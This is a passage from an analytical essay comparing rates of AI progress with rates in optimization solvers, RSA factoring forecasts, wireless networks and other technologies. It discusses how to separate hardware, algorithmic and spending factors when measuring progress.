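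The 82-year figure is an estimate. Slides by Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, report an actual run on what looks like the same model, with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. In November 2002, a computer with a 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor began solving it with the 1988 version of the CPLEX solver and finished after 29.8 days. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same kind of processor, which makes it about 43,500 times faster.

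Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so somebody seems to have scaled up the measured time by a round estimate of hardware progress. The software gain is therefore well measured, but only for one model, and the hardware gain is an assumption.

That model also improved much more than most. In an earlier study, Bixby estimated that machines and algorithms had each become about 1,000 times faster at solving linear programs. Together, these gains amount to 2.7× a year over the fourteen years from 1987 to 2001. The model's software gain was 43 times as large as Bixby's estimate for algorithms. Bixby also reports little improvement in linear programming algorithms after 2004.

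### Averaging over many problems

Koch, Berthold and colleagues measured both factors over a larger set of problems in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). To measure the hardware gain, they ran the same old software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a recent Intel processor. The newer machine was 21 times faster on average across 33 linear programs, with individual speedups ranging from 16 to 47 times. A second test with a different algorithm gave a speedup of 20 times.

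To measure progress in software, the researchers ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the recent machine. Commercial solvers can differ in speed by a factor of 1,000 on a single problem, so they used the fastest solver from each period for every problem. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the newer solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones.

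| Type of problem | Hardware | Software | Total over about 20 years | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20× (1.16× a year) | 9× (1.12×) | 180× | 1.3× |
| Mixed-integer | 20× (1.16× a year) | 50× (1.22×) | 1,000× | 1.4× |

These rates are far below the 3.2× a year in Grötschel's example, partly because the hardware factor measures how fast a processor runs an old program and ignores the processor's price. Old solvers mostly use one processor core at a time, while the new ones could use up to eight. Any gain from the extra cores is therefore counted as software, although it also depends on newer hardware.

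The averages also leave out the problems on which progress was greatest. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017 within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new solvers typically needed 104 seconds for these. The speed-up is unknown because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

A common workaround is to count an unfinished run as ending at the time limit, or at some multiple of it. Koch and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The first row below uses all the problems that both generations solved, and the other rows use the 2017 collection.

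| Time assigned to a run that didn't finish | Apparent software gain | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the problem out | 50× | 1.22× |
| 1 hour | 37× | 1.20× |
| 24 hours | 335× | 1.34× |
| 10 days | 1,647× | 1.45× |
| 100 days | 8,125× | 1.57× |

The researchers preferred to report the 50× gain separately from the share of problems that had become solvable. They describe one very large linear program that no solver could handle when it was published in January 2008. A solver first solved it in April 2009, after 139 days of computing, and by about 2020 a larger machine needed only 16.5 hours. That later gain is 200-fold, but the researchers call the first year's progress "infinite" because the problem went from unsolvable to solvable. Measuring progress in AI involves the same difficulty when a new model does something that older methods couldn't do with any practical amount of compute.

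The choice of problems also introduces bias in both directions. People tend to add a problem to a benchmark because it is hard for existing software, and developers then tune their software on the published benchmarks. Both practices favour newer solvers. But companies avoid formulating problems in ways that current solvers can't handle, so benchmarks contain too few problems that only future software will solve.

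Harder problems usually show larger gains. In a comparison of versions of the CPLEX solver from 1997 and 2002, the average mixed-integer program ran 12 times faster, but those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours ran 528 times faster. This resembles the scale-dependent improvements in AI, although some of the difference may be luck. Reordering the rows and columns of a problem can change the solution time a great deal. If researchers select problems because the old solver was slow, they will include some that it solved slowly only by chance.

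### Multiplying the steps or comparing the ends

The solver studies also allow a rare comparison between a chain of small gains and a direct measurement. A study that Koch and colleagues cite timed the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on 1,734 mixed-integer programs and found an average speedup of 68×. Bixby, apparently using the same collection of problems, multiplied the speedups between successive versions and got 29,530×. Over sixteen years, these totals work out to 1.3× and 1.9× a year.

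Neither method is clearly right. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit of 30,000 seconds, so if the unfinished runs were counted as 30,000 seconds, the direct comparison understates the gain. Multiplying the speedups between consecutive versions avoids some of this error because consecutive versions can solve more of the same problems. But the problems that show the largest difference between two versions change over time. If each new version brings the largest speedups on problems that have only just become solvable, the product combines gains from different sets of problems and may exceed the speedup on any single problem.

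The larger number is better known. *Designing a Digital Future* also gives an algorithmic gain of about 30,000 for mixed-integer programs between 1991 and 2008. The 1.9× a year given earlier for mixed-integer solvers is also about the same as the chained rate. An AI forecaster who compounds yearly estimates of algorithmic progress uses Bixby's method, but usually has no direct comparison over sixteen years to check the result against.

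Hardware and software gains may also reinforce each other less than they used to. A solver for mixed-integer programs searches a tree of possibilities, and most new methods make the tree smaller. New processors mainly add cores, which can explore many branches at once but help less when there are few. In the tests by Koch and colleagues, the old software solved two of 339 problems without any branching, and the new software solved 25. The researchers describe the two kinds of progress as partly "non-synergistic". If so, a forecast that multiplies separate trends for cores and methods would be too high.

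### Codebreaking has all three factors

In RSA, a widely used encryption system, each user publishes a number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who can factor the number, meaning find those two primes, can read the user's messages. The number must be long enough that no attacker could factor it while the messages still need to be secret.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Lenstra and Verheul recommended key lengths for the next few decades, which required forecasting what attackers would be able to do. They gave each of three trends a doubling time.

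| Factor | Doubling time | Growth a year | Share (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 18 months | 1.59× | 46.5% |
| Attackers' budgets | 10 years | 1.07× | 7% |
| Efficiency of factoring algorithms | 18 months | 1.59× | 46.5% |
| Product | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 100% |

Their unit was the MIPS year, the amount of computing that a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, does in a year. They assumed that an attack needing 500,000 MIPS years was out of reach for commercial purposes in 1982. In a later year y, the amount out of reach is

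500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10)

The first power of two stands for cheaper computation and the second for bigger budgets, so the result is physical compute. To include better algorithms, they multiplied it by

2^((y − 1999)/1.5)

because their starting point was a factorisation from 1999. The total is then effective compute, with the methods of 1999 as the reference algorithm. For 2020, the formulas give 2.9 × 10¹⁴ MIPS years of physical compute and 4.8 × 10¹⁸ of effective compute. According to the authors' run-time formula, this is what the 1999 methods would need to factor a number of 1,881 bits (binary digits), so they recommended at least that length for 2020.

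The paper made the same calculation as AI forecasters almost two decades before Cotra's report, but the evidence for its factors is uneven. It checked its assumed trend in the price of computation against machines designed to break an older cipher. In 1980, researchers estimated that a $50 million machine could break the cipher in two days. At the assumed rate, a $1 million machine in 1993 should have needed about six hours, and a detailed design from that year was expected to take 3.5. But a $130,000 machine built in 1998 was 24 times slower than the trend implied, which the paper attributes to the project's small scale.

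They assumed, without measuring them, that attackers' budgets would grow as fast as US gross national product, which had roughly doubled every ten years before correcting for inflation. The 2.5× a year in the DeepMind calculation would raise spending 9,500-fold over ten years.

For algorithms, Lenstra and Verheul report that their recommended key lengths do not change significantly if they start from the record factorisations of 1988 or 1994 instead of 1999. This is a weak test, because even a large change in the attacker's effort changes the recommended length only modestly. The run-time formulas for factoring allow a stricter test.

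In 1988, researchers factored a 333-bit number using about 30 MIPS years. In 1999, a 512-bit number took less than 10,000. Calculating how much algorithms improved requires an estimate of how much harder the longer number was to factor. The formula for the number field sieve, the fastest method in 1999, implies about 2,500 times as much work, or 75,000 MIPS years. Algorithms therefore improved about 7.5-fold in eleven years, or 1.2× a year. The formula for the quadratic sieve, an older method that scales less well, implies 27,000 times as much work, which makes the improvement 81-fold, or 1.5× a year.

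Both formulas are approximations, so the results are rough. But like the comparison of transformers with LSTMs, they depend on the reference algorithm, and both are lower than the assumed 1.59×. Using the 1988 record with the paper's own formula makes the estimated capability of attackers in 2020 about 20 times larger, but the recommended key grows only from 1,881 to about 2,060 bits.

The authors also preferred to overestimate the attacker, because a key that is somewhat too long slows encryption a little, while one that is too short may expose everything it protects. Their 2.7× a year is therefore a planning assumption and not quite a best estimate.

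*Key Lengths*, a 2004 handbook chapter by Lenstra, drops the budget term and combines only hardware and algorithmic progress. Under its "double Moore factoring law", the cost of factoring a given number halves every nine months, or falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. Lenstra assumed that hardware and algorithms had progressed independently and would continue to do so. He also noted that Moore's law may be partly self-fulfilling, because the chip industry organises its work to keep up with it, while nothing similar keeps factoring research on schedule.

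Factoring algorithms have continued to improve. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020), Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues report factoring a 795-bit number with much less computation than they had expected from earlier records. They credit better variants of the algorithm and carefully chosen settings.

Algorithmic progress on one problem doesn't guarantee progress on another. Elliptic curve encryption relies on a different mathematical problem from RSA, and in 2001 the best general attack dated from 1978. Since then, researchers had found little more than a way to divide the work among many computers. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assumed by default that algorithms would not improve further. With the same budgets and chips, an attacker's effective computing power then grows 1.7× a year, instead of 2.7× against RSA. An AI forecaster who applies an algorithmic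 factor from text prediction to another skill assumes that progress on the two is more alike than it was for these two ciphers.

### Wireless networks and scientific computing

Two other fields have similar-looking figures, but no one has measured all the factors in either. Cooper's law describes exponential growth in the capacity of wireless networks. By one widely repeated account, capacity rose a million-fold in sixty years, with a factor of 1,600 from more base stations, 30 from more radio spectrum and at most 10 from better communication theory. Those factors multiply to at most 480,000, less than half of the claimed million. Luo, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *PHY Research Is Sick but Curable*, call the breakdown a speculation.

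One test compared mobile download speeds in 138 countries. The number of phone towers per subscriber and the amount of spectrum in use explained 41% of the differences between countries. Adding a country's research papers or patents raised this by only 4 to 9 percentage points. That fits the idea that research mattered less than construction, but it is weak evidence, because a country can buy equipment based on research done elsewhere. The comparison also covers roughly one point in time, so it gives no yearly growth factors.

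Building more base stations is close to a spending factor, but multiplying by their number assumes that each new station adds as much capacity as the last. The chip maker Qualcomm claimed this was true of small cells. *Are We Approaching the Fundamental Limits of Wireless Network Densification?* (2015) argues that capacity growth from adding stations must eventually plateau.

Scientific simulation has good figures for hardware. Keyes (2012) drew them from results of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. The cost of a billion delivered operations per second fell from $2.5 million in 1989 to $8 in 2009, a factor of 1.9 a year. The speed applications achieved rose from one billion operations per second in 1988 to 1.35 million billion in 2008, a factor of 2 a year.

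Multiplying speed by unit cost gives $2.5 million at the start and $10.8 million at the end, a rise of about 1.08× a year. This may not be what anyone spent, because the machine with the lowest cost per operation is usually not the fastest. The figures also leave out improvements in numerical methods, so they measure physical compute at most.

### The cases side by side

Of these cases, only the codebreaking forecast includes price-performance, spending and algorithms, and its spending factor was an assumption. The yearly rates below are in different units, so they don't show which field progressed fastest.

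| Case | Factors multiplied | Is spending one? | What stays fixed | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip complexity, 1959–1975 | Chip area, finer lines, cleverness | No | What counts as a component | 2.0× |
| One production-planning model, 1988–2003 | Processor speed, solver software | No | The problem | 3.2× |
| Linear programs, about 2001–2020 | Processor speed, solver software | No | Problems that both generations can solve | 1.3× |
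| Mixed-integer programs, about 2001–2020 | Processor speed, solver software | No | Problems that both generations can solve | 1.4× |
| Factoring, forecast from 1999 | Computation per dollar, budgets, algorithms | Yes, assumed to follow US output | The number to be factored | 2.7× |
| AI, the DeepMind calculation | Price-performance, spending, algorithms | Yes, from the past decade's investment | A level of performance | 11× |

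## Which part of the figure can be compared with other technologies?

Published rates of technological improvement usually measure what a buyer gets per dollar, per kilogram or per unit of some other constraint, and leave out total spending. The comparable figure for AI is therefore 4.5× a year for chips and algorithms together, or 1.5× for chips alone. The ten-fold figure also includes budgets that grow 2.5× a year, so it isn't comparable to the usual rates for solar panels or DNA sequencing.

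### What the datasets measure

Christopher Magee's group at MIT has collected many of these rates. The group divides technology into domains, each covering devices that serve one function using one body of knowledge. For each domain, Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, use a performance metric that measures the function and includes the factors that affect a buyer's decision. For solar panels, the metric is watts per dollar. They then fit an exponential curve to performance q over time t:

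q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

The improvement rate is k, a continuous rate. The yearly growth factor is e^k.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists measured rates of improvement for 30 domains, fitted only to devices that set a new record. The table converts some of these rates to yearly percentages.

| Domain | Metric | Continuous rate (k) | Growth a year |
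|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 92% |
| Wireless telecommunication | Data per second | 0.504 | 66% |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | 44% |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 34% |
| Median of the 30 domains | | 0.148 | 16% |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 10% |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 0.057 | 6% |
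| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 0.012 | 1% |

The exponential growth rate k and the annual percentage increase are nearly equal for slow technologies but not for fast ones. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give the range across domains as 3% to 65% a year, but these are values of k, and a k of 0.65 means growth of 92% a year.

Nine of the 30 metrics include cost, always as a divisor, and none includes total spending. The choice of divisor seems to matter little. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports similar rates per dollar and per unit of volume, for example. It gives piston engines a k of 0.071 per dollar, compared with 0.057 per kilogram in the table. Magee (2007) explains in a set of slides that the approach covers technical capability and leaves out diffusion,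 the spread of a technology among its users. Growth in spending is mostly part of diffusion.

A few metrics do increase with size. The aircraft metric multiplies passengers by speed, so a larger, more expensive plane counts as an improvement even if each seat costs the same. But it measures a single plane, so an airline that buys ten more doesn't raise the rate.

The measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) predicts rates for 1,757 domains from how central each domain's patents are in the patent citation network. The average predicted rate is 19% a year. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, more than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year, with rates from 2% for hair and wrinkle removal to 216% for a kind of information exchange system.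 If the 216% is a value of k, as the method implies, that domain improves 8.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.2-fold that a 216% annual increase would give.

That would put some software close to the ten-fold AI figure without any growth in spending. I would be wary of it, though.

The patent method estimates k for electronic computation at 1.02, about three times the measured value of 0.33. Nobody has measured k for most of the fast-improving software domains.

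### Taking spending out of the AI figure

The table removes one factor at a time from the DeepMind calculation.

| What the figure includes | Growth factor | Yearly percentage | Continuous rate (k) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 11.25× | 1,025% | 2.42 | 3.4 months |
| The same, rounded down | 10× | 900% | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5× | 350% | 1.50 | 5.5 months |
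| Chips alone | 1.5× | 50% | 0.41 | 21 months |

Percentages make the steps look larger than they are. Removing spending from the first row cuts the percentage by two thirds but the continuous rate k by only 38%. Continuous rates are the better scale for comparing technologies because they add when factors multiply.

On that scale, AI chips would rank fifth if they were added to the 30 measured domains, behind optical telecommunication, wireless telecommunication, magnetic resonance imaging and memory chips. This is fast, but normal for information technology. The rank also depends on the period. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that computing performance per dollar grew 55% a year from 1940 to about 2000. Growth was less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% after 1980. For graphics processors released between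 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year.

Chips and algorithms together have a k of 1.50, more than twice that of optical telecommunication, the fastest measured domain. The algorithmic factor is uncertain, but AI probably keeps its lead. Tadepalli's 90% interval for the algorithmic part of the fall in inference prices is 1.54× to 6.75× a year. Multiplying this by 1.5 for chips gives 2.3× to 10×, and even the low end is above optical telecommunication's 1.92×. However, AI would drop to second place if algorithms improved by only 12% a year, as in Whitfill's first-pass correction.

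Like these datasets, the 4.5× figure measures how much more a buyer gets for the same money. The figure that includes spending helps estimate how much AI the world will have or how large the biggest training run will be. A power company planning for new data centres needs to know about budgets, just as a grid operator needs to know how many solar panels people will install as well as what each one costs.

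### Adding spending to solar power

The same multiplication works for solar panels. In Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, the inflation-adjusted price falls from $106.09 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. A dollar therefore bought 279 times as many watts in 2019 as in 1976, a gain of 14% a year. Over the same period, the world's installed capacity rose from 0.3 megawatts to 578,553 megawatts, or 40% a year.

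If yearly purchases grew as fast as installed capacity, then spending on panels grew by 1.40 ÷ 1.14 = 1.23× a year.

| Technology | Gain per dollar | Growth in spending | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 1976–2019 | 1.14× | 1.23× | 1.40× |
| AI, the DeepMind calculation | 4.5× | 2.5× | 11.25× |

Including spending raises solar's rate from 14% to 40% a year. Over ten years, 14% compounds to 3.7× and 40% to 29×.

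The 1976 starting point is tiny, which could exaggerate the growth, but more recent figures give a similar result. Our World in Data (2025) reports that the world took about a year to add a gigawatt of solar capacity in 2004 and a day in 2023. That means annual installations grew by 36% a year. The prices are for the panel only (Our World in Data, *Solar photovoltaic module price*, 2025), so the calculation leaves out the cost of installation.

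AI's 11.25× includes growth in spending, but solar's 1.14× does not. Comparing them directly makes AI appear to grow 18 times as fast, measured by k. The ratio is 7 if both figures include spending and 11 if neither does. AI is far ahead in every case, but the mismatched comparison overstates its lead by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

### OpenAI's comparison of 2020

OpenAI made an early comparison of this kind in a post about Hernandez and Brown (2020), the study of image classifiers that Cotra later relied on. The study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the operations needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The post compared the resulting doubling time with those of three other technologies.

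| Trend | Doubling time | Continuous rate (k) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 10 months | 0.83 | 130% |
| Algorithms for matching AlexNet | 16 months | 0.52 | 68% |
| Transistor density | 2 years | 0.35 | 41% |
| Solar energy | 6 years | 0.12 | 12% |

OpenAI rightly left spending out of the comparison with other technologies. Hernandez and Brown also produced a figure that included spending. They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, or 14× a year over six years. Most of that growth came from a 300,000-fold rise in physical compute.

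But the comparison also leaves out improvements in chips, which understates AI's progress relative to any technology measured per dollar. Hernandez and Brown estimate that Moore's law gave an 11× gain over the same seven years. Multiplying this by the 44× gain from algorithms gives 484×, or a doubling about every nine months, which is close to OpenAI's figure for DNA sequencing.

Later estimates rank the technologies differently. Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 8.4 months for language model algorithms, which is faster than OpenAI's 10 months for DNA sequencing even without better chips. Triulzi and Magee's data, which run from 1970 to 2004, imply that sequencing doubled only every 28 months. OpenAI's figure presumably reflects later years, when sequencing machines improved faster. Solar prices from 1976 to 2019 imply a doubling every 5.3 years, close to the earlier figure.

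The method behind the AlexNet result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30× instead of 44× if its developers had stopped there. On other tasks, OpenAI found much faster progress over shorter periods, including a 61-fold reduction in compute over three years for translation and a five-fold reduction over three months for the video game Dota 2. It warned that it had too few data points to know how well any of these rates generalise.

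### Do better algorithms count as better technology?

The main reason to count algorithmic gains is that buyers pay for a result. Someone who wants a correct answer to a chemistry question doesn't care whether new chips or new methods made it cheaper. Benson and Magee's definition doesn't separate the two either. For example, watts per dollar reflects both better solar cells and cheaper ways of making them. Magee also treats software as technology, and told MIT News that the domains predicted to outpace chips rely mainly on software and algorithms.

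It is hard to find a unit for AI that works like a watt. Ten solar panels produce ten times the power of one, so cutting the price per watt to a tenth is the same as getting ten times as many watts for the same money. But ten copies of a weak model don't add up to a strong one. AI researchers therefore hold performance fixed and track the cost, which can give a very different rate from holding the cost fixed and tracking performance.

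Given the scaling exponent of 0.093 from the small transformer experiments, a model's prediction error falls by 13% when effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, it rises 15% a year for a fixed budget, about the same as the median domain in Triulzi and Magee's data. This definition is arbitrary, but there is no agreed unit, and depending on the choice, AI can look either faster than every measured technology or quite typical.

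The price of using a model can also fall partly because the developer spent more on training it. Tadepalli notes that developers can cut the compute needed for inference about ten-fold by using ten to a hundred times as much for training.

This objection applies to other technologies too. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) treats revenue, patents and cumulative production as separate measures of effort that may help explain improvement, but doesn't subtract that effort from the improvement rate. A fair comparison therefore doesn't require subtracting effort from AI's rate, although 4.5× may still be too high as a forecast of growth if budgets stopped growing.

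The short record is a bigger problem. Most of Triulzi and Magee's series cover at least two decades, while the price data behind the 3× figure for inference algorithms cover 19 months. Rates measured over short periods can be very high. In a public contest, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. This 184-fold drop came from a combination of better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) compares the AlexNet trend, at 0.75 doublings a year, with a 280-fold fall in the cost of inference over two years, at 4.1 doublings a year, and warns that the two measure different things.

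Longer records from other kinds of software show slower algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, in which gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace thought even these estimates were optimistic, because people tend to measure problems where progress is fast. In the DeepMind calculation, algorithms contribute 2.7 times as much as hardware in logarithmic terms. If they contributed only as much as hardware, the growth rate excluding spending would be 2.25× a year, still slightly faster than optical telecommunication.
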